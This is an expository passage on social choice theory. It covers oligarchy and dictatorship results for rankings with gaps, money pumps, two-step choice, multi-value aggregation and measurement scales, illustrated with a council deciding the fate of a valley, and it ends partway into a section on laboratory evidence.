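The philosopher Allan Gibbard wrote up the first of these in 1969–70 and published it decades later in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014). He was examining Frederic Schick's proposal to keep the group's ranking complete but let its ties be intransitive. Gibbard proved that any rule meeting Arrow's remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy", named after the right of a single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a decision. Under such a rule, a fixed set of people gets its way whenever its members all agree, and the group is indifferent whenever they are divided.

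Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps transitivity and gives up completeness instead. Each member has a complete ordering, and only the group's ranking may have gaps. There is again exactly one oligarchy. When all its members strictly prefer one option to another, so does the group, and when two of them have opposite strict preferences, the group leaves those options unranked. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the oligarchy is the whole group. Weymark then strengthens the unanimity condition slightly, so that an option also ranks higher when everyone finds it at least as good and someone finds it better, which leaves the unanimity rule as the only possible rule.

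Suppose all the councillors rank the reservoir above the farmland but disagree about where to rank the burial ground. A council of the kind Gibbard described, with everyone in the oligarchy, would count the burial ground as tied with both, even though it ranks the reservoir above the farmland. Weymark's council would leave the burial ground unranked against both. The difference matters less when the council has to choose, because Weymark shows that if no member ranks any options as tied, the two approaches leave the same options unbeaten.

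Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, allow gaps in both the members' rankings and the council's. They impose three conditions on comparisons of the form "A is at least as good as B": the council makes every comparison that all members make, it makes only comparisons that at least one member makes, and whether it makes a comparison depends only on which members do. With three or more options, the rules that meet these conditions and always turn partial orderings into a partial ordering are exactly the oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the council makes a comparison exactly when every member of some fixed, non-empty group K makes it. If K is the whole council, this is the unanimity rule, and if K is one person, it is dictatorship.

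Their proof is short enough to sketch. "A over B" means "A is at least as good as B", and a group *wins* a comparison if the council makes that comparison when everyone in the group makes it and no one else does.

1. The same groups win every comparison. Suppose a group G wins A over B. Let everyone rank B over C, and let only the members of G rank A over B, and therefore A over C. The council ranks A over B because G wins that comparison, and B over C because everyone agrees. By transitivity it ranks A over C, which only G supports, so G wins that comparison too. Similar steps reach every other pair.
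2. If two groups win, so do the members they have in common. Let the members of G rank A over B and the members of H rank B over C, with no other comparisons except those that transitivity forces. The council makes both comparisons and therefore ranks A over C. Only people who belong to both groups support that.
3. A winning group still wins when more people join it. Let everyone rank A over B, let only G rank B over C, and let a larger group containing G rank A over C. The council makes the first two comparisons and so the third, which exactly the larger group supports.
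4. The empty group never wins, because the council makes no comparison that nobody supports. The people common to all the winning groups therefore form a non-empty winning group of their own. This is K, and a comparison goes through exactly when all of K make it.

The same reasoning shows that K has only one member if the group's ranking must be complete. Pick any member of K, let her rank A above B, and let everyone else rank B above A. A complete ranking must contain one of these comparisons, so either she wins alone or the others win. The others can't win, because every winning group contains K and she belongs to K. So she wins alone, which means K has no other members and she is Arrow's dictator.

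The third condition is slightly stricter than Arrow's version of independence, because it does not let the council distinguish a member who strictly prefers A from one who calls A and B equal. Eisermann classifies the rules that meet the ordinary version and finds a wider variety. In one of his examples, voters 1 and 2 decide when they agree. If voter 2 is indifferent, voter 1 decides alone, but if voter 1 is indifferent, voters 2 and 3 have to agree. Every rule in the classification has a core of people with vetoes, except a trivial rule that always declares all options tied. The extra variety only affects what happens when somebody declares a tie. If the rule must treat everyone alike, only the trivial rule and the unanimity rule remain.

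A council could still choose a small oligarchy and rank more pairs. With random, independent strict rankings, the trade-off looks like this:

| Members with a veto | Chance that the council ranks a given pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | certain |
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 |

Gibbard thought both ends of this range were bad ways to govern. A small oligarchy ignores everyone outside it, and when the oligarchy includes everyone, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

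In *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, Duddy and Piggins (2016) quote that verdict and look for a milder kind of veto. Under their proportional rule, a comparison holds for the group to a degree between 0 and 1, roughly the share of members who make it. One dissenter among ten lowers the degree from 1 to 0.9, whereas under the unanimity rule she would eliminate the comparison.

Whether the proportional rule counts as transitive depends on how degrees have to combine. If two thirds of the members rank A above B and two thirds rank B above C, at least one third must rank A above C. If only half hold each of the first two rankings, there may be nobody who ranks A above C. Duddy and Piggins prove that mild vetoes are possible only if the transitivity requirement is lenient enough that A can be better than B, and B better than C, to positive degrees without A being better than C to any positive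 degree. Under a stricter requirement, each member of the oligarchy has a full veto again. The degrees also don't determine what to choose in the cyclic council, because each of the three options is better than one of the others to degree 2/3, which leaves the cycle in place.

Like Arrow's theorem, these results do not cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences.

### Asking for a top or a bottom

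Pini and colleagues showed that a form of Arrow's result holds even if a council allows gaps in most of its ranking and insists only on a clear top. Call an option a top option if no other option is strictly better, and a bottom option if it is strictly better than no other. Suppose there are at least two members and three options, and members may submit any partial orderings. Suppose also that in the council's ranking, either the top options all tie with each other or the bottom options do. Any rule that then meets the unanimity and independence conditions has at least one *weak dictator*, a member whom the council never contradicts. Whenever she strictly prefers one option to another, the council either agrees or leaves the pair unranked.

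Under the unanimity rule, every member is a weak dictator, so having one may not sound so bad. But the rule does not meet the theorem's requirement, because it often leaves several unranked options at the top and several at the bottom.

Endriss and Grandi require the members' rankings, as well as the council's, to have a top (an option at least as good as all the others) or a bottom (an option that all the others are at least as good as). Their conclusion is harsher, because under their three conditions the rule must be a full dictatorship, in which the council adopts one member's ranking, gaps included.

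The reason is much the same as with completeness. Suppose everyone ranks the reservoir above the farmland. One group also ranks the reservoir above the burial ground, so its members have the reservoir at the top. Everyone else also ranks the burial ground above the farmland, so they have the farmland at the bottom. Nobody makes any other comparison. The council's ranking has a top or a bottom only if it includes the first group's extra comparison or the second group's. So one of any two such groups wins, and K again shrinks to one person.

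Endriss and Grandi add that conditions other than having a top or a bottom also produce a dictator. One is that every member ranks at least one pair and the council must do the same. Another, which Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proposed in 1991, is that the council must rank any pair that at least one member has ranked.

Majority voting does better if members' rankings are known to follow certain patterns. Pini and colleagues use a version without ties, in which the council ranks one option above another only if the members who do so outnumber those who disagree or leave the pair unranked. They show that this rule meets the unanimity and independence conditions, with no weak dictator, for certain profiles in which nobody ranks three options in a chain. Any two majorities share a member, so if the council ranked the reservoir above the burial ground and the burial ground above the farmland,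 some member would have to rank all three in that order, which these profiles rule out. The result fits councils whose members each know about only one or two of the options.

They also extend an older result by Amartya Sen to people with more complete rankings. Majority voting works if, however one fills in everyone's gaps, each set of three options contains one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The rankings of the three councillors in the cycle fail this test because each option appears once in every position.

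### Choosing without a best option

The council has to do something with the valley even if its ranking has gaps. Sen argued that it should choose a *maximal option*, meaning one that no available option is better than. This is less demanding than choosing the best option, which has to be at least as good as every other. He illustrated the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, both are maximal even though neither is best. Both are also better than starving, so it should eat one of them.

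As Weymark notes, a transitive ranking of finitely many options always has at least one maximal option, and if there is a best option, the maximal options are exactly the best ones. In the example with two dams, the cheaper reservoir (A+) is ranked above the original reservoir (A), and the burial ground (B) is unranked against both. A+ and B are therefore maximal but A is not, so the council can safely drop the more expensive dam without deciding what the graves are worth.

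This is more useful when the first ranking eliminates more options. With strict rankings and the unanimity rule, a council has a single maximal option only if all its members have the same favourite. For three councillors and three options, that happens in 24 of the 216 profiles. For ten people ranking three options at random, the chance is 1 in 19,683. Usually, the council is left with several options and no rule for choosing among them.

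Choosing a set of winners directly, without first ranking the options for the group, doesn't help either. Pini and colleagues consider rules under which an option wins alone if it is everyone's only top option, and winners remain winners if members come to prefer them more. With at least two members, at least three options and no ties, every such rule has a weak dictator, meaning someone who always has at least one of her top options among the winners. One rule that meets both conditions declares everyone's top options winners. This makes every member a weak dictator, and a council using the rule to decide about the valley would often fail to eliminate any options.

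### The money pump

The best-known objection to choosing maximal options is that it can leave the council worse off than when it started. In the series of choices that Chang and Broome disagree about, the council gives up the cheaper dam for the burial ground, and then the burial ground for the original dam. Choosing maximal options permits both steps. If the cheaper dam would have saved £2 million, the council loses that saving.

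If an engineering firm then offers to sell the council the cheaper design for £1 million, the council should accept, since it comes out £1 million ahead. The council is then back where it started, minus the fee, and the cycle can repeat. Philosophers call this a money pump, and some conclude from it that a rational ranking cannot have gaps.

One reply is that nothing forces the council to make these swaps. The gap in its ranking merely leaves it with no reason against either swap, whereas a council that strictly preferred the burial ground to the cheaper dam, and the original dam to the burial ground, would have a reason to make each swap that leads to the loss. Defenders of completeness can answer that sensible rules of choice should exclude a pointless loss, and that the rule "choose any maximal option" permits this one.

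The council could therefore adopt a stricter rule of refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. After moving from the cheaper dam to the burial ground, it could stay there or go back, but it could not accept the original dam. Critics object that this makes the choice depend on the past. Another council with the same rankings and the same two options could build the original dam if it had never considered the cheaper one. This seems a more serious objection to a theory of individual rationality than to a way of running a council, which records its decisions and has to deal with their consequences. The objection is harder to answer after an election, when new members may see no reason to honour a choice they did not make.

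Planning ahead also works if the council knows which votes are coming and can bind itself. It compares the outcomes of the possible sequences of votes and rules out any that end with the original dam, because another ends with the cheaper dam. A simpler precaution is to change plans only for something better. A council that did this would never switch from the cheaper dam to the burial ground. But it would also never switch away from the burial ground if it had started there, so the starting point would determine the outcome.

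The money pump is therefore a weak argument against gaps, since a council can avoid the loss without ranking the graves against the water. It does show that the rule "choose any maximal option" is not enough for a series of decisions. Each remedy settles the open comparison using something outside the ranking, such as the council's history or the plan it started with.

### Adding a second criterion

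The council could be more open about this, and use its ranking to remove every option that is worse than another, then choose among the rest by a second criterion. *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice* (Herlitz 2019) shows that such procedures risk breaking a basic requirement of consistent choice. The requirement is that the right choice from a list should still be the right choice if other options are removed from the list.

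Suppose the council breaks deadlocks with a randomly drawn order that puts the original reservoir (A) first, the burial ground (B) second and the cheaper reservoir (A+) third.

| Available options | Remaining after the first step | Council's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A+, A and B | A+ and B | B |
| A and B | A and B | A |
| A+ and B | A+ and B | B |
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ |

With all three options available, the cheaper dam eliminates the original one, and the burial ground wins because it comes ahead of the cheaper dam in the hat order. If the engineers withdraw the cheaper design, which the council was not going to choose anyway, the council builds the original dam. Making the dam cheaper therefore causes it to lose to the burial ground, and a councillor who wanted to save the graves could do so by commissioning a cheaper design.

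The choices from pairs also form a cycle, with A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+. As with the majority cycle, whoever arranges a series of two-way votes can choose the result. The cycle also weakens Puppe and Tasnádi's case for requiring a complete group ranking. They reason that a group must choose in the end, and that if it chose from every possible shortlist, its choices would resolve every gap. Here the choices do resolve the gaps, but they do not fit into any ranking.

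Herlitz (2020) argues in *Nondeterminacy, cycles and rational choice* that gaps can produce cycles in the ranking of the options itself. If so, every option in the cycle is worse than some other option, and a council that chooses only maximal options may have nothing it is allowed to choose. Weymark's guarantee assumes transitivity, so it does not apply to such a ranking.

Someone could defend two-step choice by denying that a council needs one ranking for all occasions. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's impossibility mainly to the combination of independence and a requirement he calls fixity. Fixity requires that a social preference relation determine the choice and stay the same whatever options are available. A council that gives up fixity can let the cheaper dam affect the choice between the other two options. That may be reasonable when a new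 option gives new information about the old ones. In the valley, the cheaper dam gives no such information, and the hat order has no connection with dams or graves.

Herlitz's own suggestion is to limit which second criteria are permissible, much as some theories of vagueness limit the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. If the council accepts only second criteria that agree with every comparison in its first ranking, it rules out the hat order, which ranks the original dam above the cheaper one although the council has already judged the cheaper one better. Any order without ties that meets this condition gives consistent choices from every list.

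But the council has then adopted a complete ranking after all, which brings back the problem that gaps in the group's ranking were supposed to solve. Suppose it ranks options by the unanimity rule and fills any gaps from a fixed order, with the reservoir first, the burial ground second and the farmland last, departing from that order only where unanimity requires it. Councillor 1 ranks the reservoir first, the farmland second and the burial ground last, and the other two have the reverse ranking. They disagree about every pair, so the council follows the fixed order. Councillor 1 then moves the farmland to the top and changes nothing else. Now everyone ranks the farmland above the reservoir, so the council must too. It can no longer rank both the reservoir above the burial ground and the burial ground above the farmland, so it has to reverse at least one of those rankings, although nobody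 has changed their mind about either pair. This violates the independence condition. Unless the councillors can fill the gaps by reasoning together, a council that wants consistent choices from every list of options will have to give up one of Arrow's other conditions.

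## Several values within each person and across people

A councillor who has no overall ranking of the reservoir and the burial ground may still rank them clearly by each thing she cares about. Combining these rankings is much like combining the council members' views, and Arrow's theorem can apply to both.

### A vote among one person's values

Suppose the councillor ranks the three options like this:

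| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply | Reservoir (A) | Burial ground (B) | Farmland (C) |
| Respect for the dead | Burial ground (B) | Farmland (C) | Reservoir (A) |
| Local food | Farmland (C) | Reservoir (A) | Burial ground (B) |

She ranks the farmland last for water because fertiliser would run into the river. She ranks the reservoir above the burial ground for food because it would irrigate fields downstream. If she prefers whichever of two options does better on most of her values, she prefers the reservoir to the burial ground, the burial ground to the farmland, and the farmland to the reservoir. The three councillors produced the same cycle between them. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* finds such a cycle in someone who compares three universities by their publications, teaching and external impact.

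Arrow's theorem also limits other ways of combining rankings. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, explain how to apply the theorem to values by treating each value as if it were a person with a ranking. With at least two values and at least three options, no rule for combining the rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions.

The philosopher Samir Okasha made the same point in 2011 about scientists who judge theories by several criteria. Stegenga (2015) illustrates it in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* with two ancient theories of the heavens, Ptolemy's, which is more accurate, and Eudoxus's, which is simpler.

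A councillor who has to build her ordering from several others may therefore face Arrow's problem before anyone votes.

### Where values differ from voters

Arrow's conditions may be less reasonable for values than for people. A councillor who always follows one of her values is not being unfair to the others in the way a council would be if it always followed one member. Stegenga mentions a proposal by the philosopher Marcel Weber that scientists could always choose between theories by their fruitfulness. Stegenga replies that Arrow's ban on dictators allows very unequal weights, and rules out only a criterion that always prevails however the theories rank on the others.

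A councillor could put her values in order of priority, choosing the option that best respects the dead and considering the water supply only to break ties. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. But under it she would give up any amount of water to avoid disturbing one grave, and few people hold their values that strictly.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the unrestricted domain in 1985. She argued that the facts about the options determine how each value ranks them, so if flooding the graves is disrespectful, a rule doesn't need to cover the case where it is respectful. Hedden and Nebel reply that people often don't know how the options compare on each value, and so need a rule that covers several possibilities. They also show that a similar impossibility can arise from a single set of facts, if the options are varied enough and the rule depends only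 on how they fare on each value.

That second reply helps little in the valley, which has only three options. A councillor who knows how each value ranks them can work out the one answer she needs without adopting a general rule. But the council still needs a general rule for rankings it has not yet seen.

Another possible difference is that one person can weigh her own values directly, for example by asking how much water would justify moving one grave. Hedden and Nebel doubt that this is easier than comparing people. Comparing two people's welfare at least involves the same kind of thing, whereas they find it nonsensical to compare how much someone knows with how much pleasure she has. But people make trade-offs between such things all the time. We need to explain whether those trade-offs follow from the values themselves or depend on a further judgement.

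### Whether to combine people or values first

A council has several members, who each consider several values. Suppose it has ruled out the farmland and is comparing the reservoir with the burial ground on water supply, jobs and wildlife. The table shows which option each councillor thinks is better on each value.

| | Water supply | Jobs | Wildlife | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Reservoir | Reservoir | Burial ground | Reservoir |
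| Councillor 2 | Reservoir | Burial ground | Reservoir | Reservoir |
| Councillor 3 | Burial ground | Burial ground | Burial ground | Burial ground |
| Majority | Reservoir | Burial ground | Burial ground | ? |

If each councillor first reaches an overall view and the council then votes, the reservoir wins by two to one. If the council first votes on each value and then counts how many values favour each option, the burial ground wins by two to one. Majority voting usually works well with two options, but here the result depends on the order of the steps.

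This is a form of the *Ostrogorski paradox*, named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski. Three people can judge two options on three values in 512 ways, and the two procedures disagree in 72 of them, or about one in seven.

A stricter form is less common. Suppose three councillors each favour the reservoir on two of the three values, with a different pair for each, and two more favour the burial ground on all three. The burial ground wins by three to two on every value, yet three of the five councillors favour the reservoir overall. According to *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox*, the chance of this strict form stays below 2% for large electorates with three issues. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that it cannot occur when the majorities on the separate issues average at least three quarters.

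Nurmi applies the three-by-three table to one person choosing between two job applicants on the advice of three colleagues. He concludes that the person's preference is incomplete, because each procedure rules out one of the two possible preferences. This doesn't seem to follow from the disagreement between the two procedures, because the person could have a good reason to trust one of them over the other.

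Both procedures also give the values equal weight, which Nurmi states as an assumption. This is itself a judgment about how much each value matters, and different weights can change the result. If everyone agrees that water supply counts three times as much as jobs or wildlife, the reservoir wins under both procedures. If only Councillor 1 departs from equal weights, and cares about wildlife more than about water and jobs together, her overall preference switches to the burial ground, which then wins under both procedures.

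The better order depends on what the councillors disagree about. If they mainly disagree about facts, such as how many jobs the dam would create, it makes sense to pool their views on each value first. If they mainly disagree about how much jobs matter, pooling by value first discards that disagreement and replaces it with one set of weights.

The problem extends beyond majority voting, since Nermuth (1992), in *Two-stage discrete aggregation*, proves an impossibility theorem for two-stage procedures more generally. Requiring unanimity avoids the problem, because the reservoir then wins only if everyone favours it on every value, whichever order the council uses. Adding up scores also avoids it, because a table of numbers has the same total whether it is summed by row or by column, but this works only if it makes sense to add the scores.

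### What richer measurement adds

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example from David Pearce to show that rankings omit how much each person stands to gain or lose. Four of five kindergarten children prefer one option because it gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only the other option would cure. The children's rankings show only that four prefer the first option and one prefers the second.

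Sen argued in 1970 that social choice should use a broader informational basis than rankings. How much this helps depends on the scale of measurement:

- An *ordinal* scale gives only the order. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 mean the same as 1, 2 and 100, and any change that keeps the order is harmless.
- An *interval* scale also allows comparisons between differences, as with temperature in Celsius. Its unit and zero are arbitrary, so each score u can become au + b, with a positive.
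- A *ratio* scale has a meaningful zero as well, as with length or mass. Only its unit is arbitrary, so u can become au, with a positive. It makes sense to say that one thing is twice as long as another, but not that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

Sen showed that measuring each person's utility on an interval scale does not avoid Arrow's result unless the utilities can also be compared between people. Stegenga illustrates why with two friends choosing a holiday. Alexa scores France at 1 and Germany at 3, while Beth scores France at 2 and Germany at 1, so Germany wins by 4 points to 3. Multiplying Beth's scores by three doesn't change her preferences, but France then wins by 7 to 6. The totals therefore mean little unless the size of one person's unit is fixed relative to the other's.

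The same applies to values. Suppose the dam has two possible designs. Design X leaves 400 graves above the water and stores 9 million cubic metres, while Design Y leaves 600 graves above the water and stores 7 million. X is then (4, 9) and Y is (6, 7), measured in hundreds of graves and millions of cubic metres.

| Units | X, sum | Y, sum | X, product | Y, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13 | 13 | 36 | 42 |
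| Grave score multiplied by ten | 49 | 67 | 360 | 420 |
| Water score multiplied by ten | 94 | 76 | 360 | 420 |

Ranking by sum gives a tie, then puts Y first, then X, although neither dam has changed. Ranking by product puts Y first every time, because a new unit multiplies both products by the same number. The Nash solution in bargaining theory also relies on this property.

The product avoids the problem of units but assumes that each scale has a meaningful zero. If the town already needs 5 million cubic metres and the council counts only water beyond that, the designs become (4, 4) and (6, 2), and X wins by 16 to 12. Scores also have to be positive. Otherwise, an option that scores −2 and −3 would get 6 and beat an option that scores −1 on both, which gets only 1 despite being better on each value. Hedden and Nebel's proof draws on a more general result by Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark.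 They showed that if negative scores are allowed and the units of different values can't be compared, any continuous ordering that ranks an option higher when it is better on every value must rank options by a single value alone.

The product also fixes how proportional changes trade off, so that doubling the water exactly makes up for halving the number of graves saved. Someone who cares more about water could square the water score before multiplying. X would then win by 324 to 294, and changing the units still wouldn't change the winner. Requiring that the result not depend on units therefore doesn't determine how much each value should count.

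Values can be added together only if they are in common units. They must also be independent, as *What is a decision problem?* (2023) explains, meaning that preferences about some of the values don't depend on how the options perform on the rest. Independence fails if saving the last few graves matters more when most of the others are already under water.

If we multiply scores within each person and add across people, the order of these steps again affects the result. Suppose two councillors score two plans for wildlife and jobs on a shared scale. The first plan gets (1, 4) from one councillor and (4, 1) from the other, and the second plan gets (3, 2) from both. If each councillor multiplies their two scores and the council adds the results, the second plan wins 12 to 8. If the council first adds the scores for each value and then multiplies the totals, the first plan wins 25 to 24.

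One common way to fix the units is to score the worst option 0 and the best option 1 on each scale, then add the scores. Peitler and Schlag prove that, for people's utilities, this is the only rule that meets certain conditions of rationality, unanimity and equal treatment once either of two restrictions is relaxed. If the group's ranking of two options may depend on which other options are available, the scale runs from the worst to the best available option. If the ranking may depend on preferences about unavailable options, the scale runs from the worst to the best of all the options that could arise in that setting.

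Both versions give extra options a lot of influence. With only the two dams, the method gives X and Y one point each. Adding a design that saves no graves and stores 8 million cubic metres stretches the scale for graves, so X's loss on graves counts for less and X wins by 1.67 to 1. If the extra design instead saves 500 graves and stores no water, Y wins by 1.78 to 1. Peitler and Schlag think that unavailable or unattractive options can provide useful context, as they do for the sick child. But neither extra dam design could win, so an engineer could break the tie by submitting a design that has no chance of being chosen.

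Comparisons between people might instead come from *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Agnes might prefer being Agnes eating meat to being Brandon eating meat. But Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, point out that people's extended preferences differ, so they have to be combined, and a relative of Arrow's theorem applies to that task. The unanimity rule would leave a huge number of comparisons open. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the independence condition, though they think other objections to extended preferences are fatal.

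### Values measured on different kinds of scale

Water can be measured in cubic metres, but it may only be possible to rank options by how well they respect the dead. A councillor could reduce everything to rankings, but she would lose the information about how much the options differ in water. She could instead turn the ranking for respect into points, as Borda's method does, but the gaps between the points would be made up because she knows only the order.

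A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that no sensible compromise exists. Suppose the values fall into groups, each with its own kind of scale, and nothing is comparable across groups. A rule for combining the values must give a complete ordering of the options for any scores, and it must rank an option higher if it is better on every value. Options with identical scores must tie, and the ranking of two options may depend only on their own scores. Tiny changes in the scores must not drastically change the ranking, and rescaling each group separately must not change it at all. Under these conditions, one group of values decides the whole ranking, and the other groups don't break ties.

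Hedden and Nebel consider several solutions and find most of them too limited. They reject the rescaling condition because it treats two kinds of change alike. If every measurement of an object doubles, someone may have switched from inches to half-inches, or the object may really be twice as large. A rule should ignore the switch of units, but it may respond to the difference in size. They therefore describe options by quantities such as "5 kg" instead of the bare number 5.

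If the clerk in the valley changes the unit, the water score rises from 9 to 90, and this should not affect the choice. But a dam that really stores ten times as much water might well deserve a different place in the ranking. If the rule only has to give the same result when units change, many ways of combining the values become possible.

One of Hedden and Nebel's illustrations divides each quantity by a fixed reference amount and adds the results. If the reference amounts are 100 graves and 1 million cubic metres, X and Y tie at 13 whatever units the clerk uses. If the reference amount for graves is 50, Y wins 19 to 17. For a value that is only ordinal, the method picks one of the many sets of numbers that would preserve the same order.

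This is a good answer to the claim that combining such values is impossible. But the reference amounts act as exchange rates, and two councillors may disagree about those rates. Hedden and Nebel don't defend any particular rule, and they accept that it may be indeterminate which one applies.

### Adding utilities when rankings have gaps

The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding utilities in 1955. It uses preferences about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of the reservoir and a 50% chance of the farmland. Suppose each member's preferences fit expected utility theory, so that the value of a lottery is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the group's preferences do too, and that the group follows its members whenever they agree. Then the group's utility for an option x must have the form

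U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ is member i's utility and wᵢ is a weight. The theorem doesn't say what the weights are. Multiplying one member's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten changes nothing, so even equal weights have no meaning until something fixes the scales.

Harsanyi assumed that everyone has a complete ranking. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) drops that assumption but keeps strong independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never changes how the two compare. If a councillor prefers the reservoir to the farmland, she must also prefer a coin toss between the reservoir and the burial ground to one between the farmland and the burial ground.

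They also require the group to respect agreement among its members, and add a condition for gaps. Roughly, if one member can't rank two options and everyone else finds them equally good, the group can't rank them either. For a finite group, the result is

f₀(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x).

This looks like Harsanyi's formula, with the weights absorbed into the utilities. But each f can now be a list of numbers instead of a single number, and two lists may be impossible to rank. In one example, a person values fame and love and finds them only roughly comparable. One number in her list is calculated with two thirds of the weight on fame and one third on love, and the other with the reverse. One unit of fame and one unit of love cannot be ranked, because each scores higher on one of the two numbers, but two units of either rank above one unit of the other.

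The formula leaves even more open than Harsanyi's. If two councillors have complete rankings with ordinary utilities u₁ and u₂, the group could use the single total u₁ + u₂, which ranks every pair of options. It could instead keep the list (u₁, u₂) and rank one option at least as high as another only if both numbers are at least as high. This is the unanimity rule, and it fits the formula because the list is the sum of (u₁, 0) and (0, u₂). Both methods add utilities, but only the single total trades the councillors' interests off against each other.

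Weights can also determine whether the group has a gap. Suppose Councillor 1 accepts several ways of scoring the options, and the reservoir's lead over the burial ground ranges from −1 to +3 across them. Councillor 2 gives the reservoir a lead of exactly 2. With equal weights, the group's range runs from +1 to +5, so it ranks the reservoir higher despite Councillor 1's gap. If Councillor 2 has a quarter of the weight of Councillor 1, the range runs from −0.5 to +3.5 and the group can't rank the options. Under the unanimity rule, Councillor 1's gap would prevent the group from ranking them in both cases.

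Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, find another weakness in this kind of result. In an earlier theorem by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon, each person has a set of acceptable utility functions, and the unanimity condition requires each of the group's utility functions to be a weighted sum of one function from each member. But the group can ignore most of the possible combinations, so it could adopt a complete ranking even if all the councillors had the same gap in their rankings.

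Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a second condition, that if no member thinks one option is at least as good as another, the group must not think so either. The group must then use every combination of its members' acceptable utility functions, although the weights may differ between combinations. If all the members have the same set of functions, the two conditions together give the group that set too, so it cannot rank the pairs of options that its members cannot rank.

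All these results are most reliable when the members agree about probabilities. If the councillors disagree about the chance that the dam will fail, Harsanyi's conclusion no longer follows, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out.

### Giving each context its own ranking

If councillors' rankings change with the weather, the council could ask for one ranking for droughts and another for other years. With three options and two contexts, each councillor can submit any of 169 pairs of orderings, and three councillors can produce 4,826,809 profiles. But if the council applies Arrow's conditions in each context, using only the rankings for that context, the theorem implies that one councillor is a dictator for droughts and one, possibly a different one, is a dictator for other years.

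The same result is easier to accept for one person's values. She might choose based on the water supply during a drought and on respect for the dead the rest of the time. Hurley describes a similar theory, which maximises total welfare unless this would leave someone below a minimum level of resources, in which case equality matters more.

Hedden and Nebel suspect that cases like this show the list of values is incomplete. If water matters more in a drought, that may be because people lack drinking water, and the number of people who lack it could be a separate value. The weights would then no longer need to change with the weather. But the councillor would have another ranking to combine with the others, so Arrow's framework would still apply.

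*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* notes that Harsanyi's theorem also requires the same weights in every situation, whether they are assigned to different people or to one person's competing interests. If a drought changes how much each councillor values the reservoir, the weight given to each councillor must still stay the same.

The list of available options can be a context too. Peitler and Schlag repeat Sen's example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take that apple if there were a second one. A separate ranking for each list of options can describe the guest's choices. Sen showed in 1993 that the impossibility remains even if the group's ranking can change with the list, as long as its ranking of any two options still depends only on how people rank those two. To avoid the impossibility,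 the group has to use more information within each list, such as people's preferences about the other options and the strength of those preferences.

A person also has to combine contexts when a decision outlasts them. The council can't build a dam for dry years and remove it for wet ones. Suppose a councillor ranks the options A–B–C in a drought, B–C–A in an ordinary year and C–A–B after a flood. If she counts the three contexts equally, she gets the original cycle again. She could weight each context by how often it occurs, but she would also have to justify those weights.

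Somebody has to decide which context applies, and that choice can determine the outcome. A councillor who wants the reservoir therefore has a reason to call a dry summer a drought. Peitler and Schlag raise a similar problem about a method that ranks options relative to a set of outcomes chosen in advance. Without further restrictions, a planner could justify almost any decision by choosing a convenient set.

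Separate rankings help if people's views within each context are similar enough. Suppose all the councillors agree that in a drought the options differ mainly in how much water they supply, and their rankings are single-peaked along that scale. Then majority voting among an odd number of councillors can't produce a cycle. This requires them to agree on what the decision is about, not just that there is a drought.

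## Laboratory evidence on whether people rank their options

If the council makes every member choose between the reservoir and the burial ground, all of them will appear to rank the two, even those who don't. This is the main obstacle to finding gaps in people's rankings by experiment. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, and a forced choice looks the same whether it reflects a firm view, a tie or a guess.

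How people rank options can also depend on how they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes experiments with options that differ on two criteria. People's preferences differ systematically depending on whether they choose between the options directly or fill in a number that would make the two equally good. A researcher who used only one of these methods would record a definite ranking and miss the conflict between them.

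Letting people decline to choose creates a different problem. People who decline may be unable to rank the options, but they may also rank them equally, want more information or object to the question. Ties alone could account for many refusals. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), 138 people picked as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most of them chose roughly as if they had a complete ranking, typically one with more than three ties. Experimenters therefore look for patterns of answers that a gap in the ranking would produce and a tie would not.

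### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered 55 participants in Maastricht bets on two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn was their chosen colour. They knew Urn A's mixture, which changed by five balls at a time over 21 questions, but not Urn B's, which stayed the same. For each question, they could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device picked for them.

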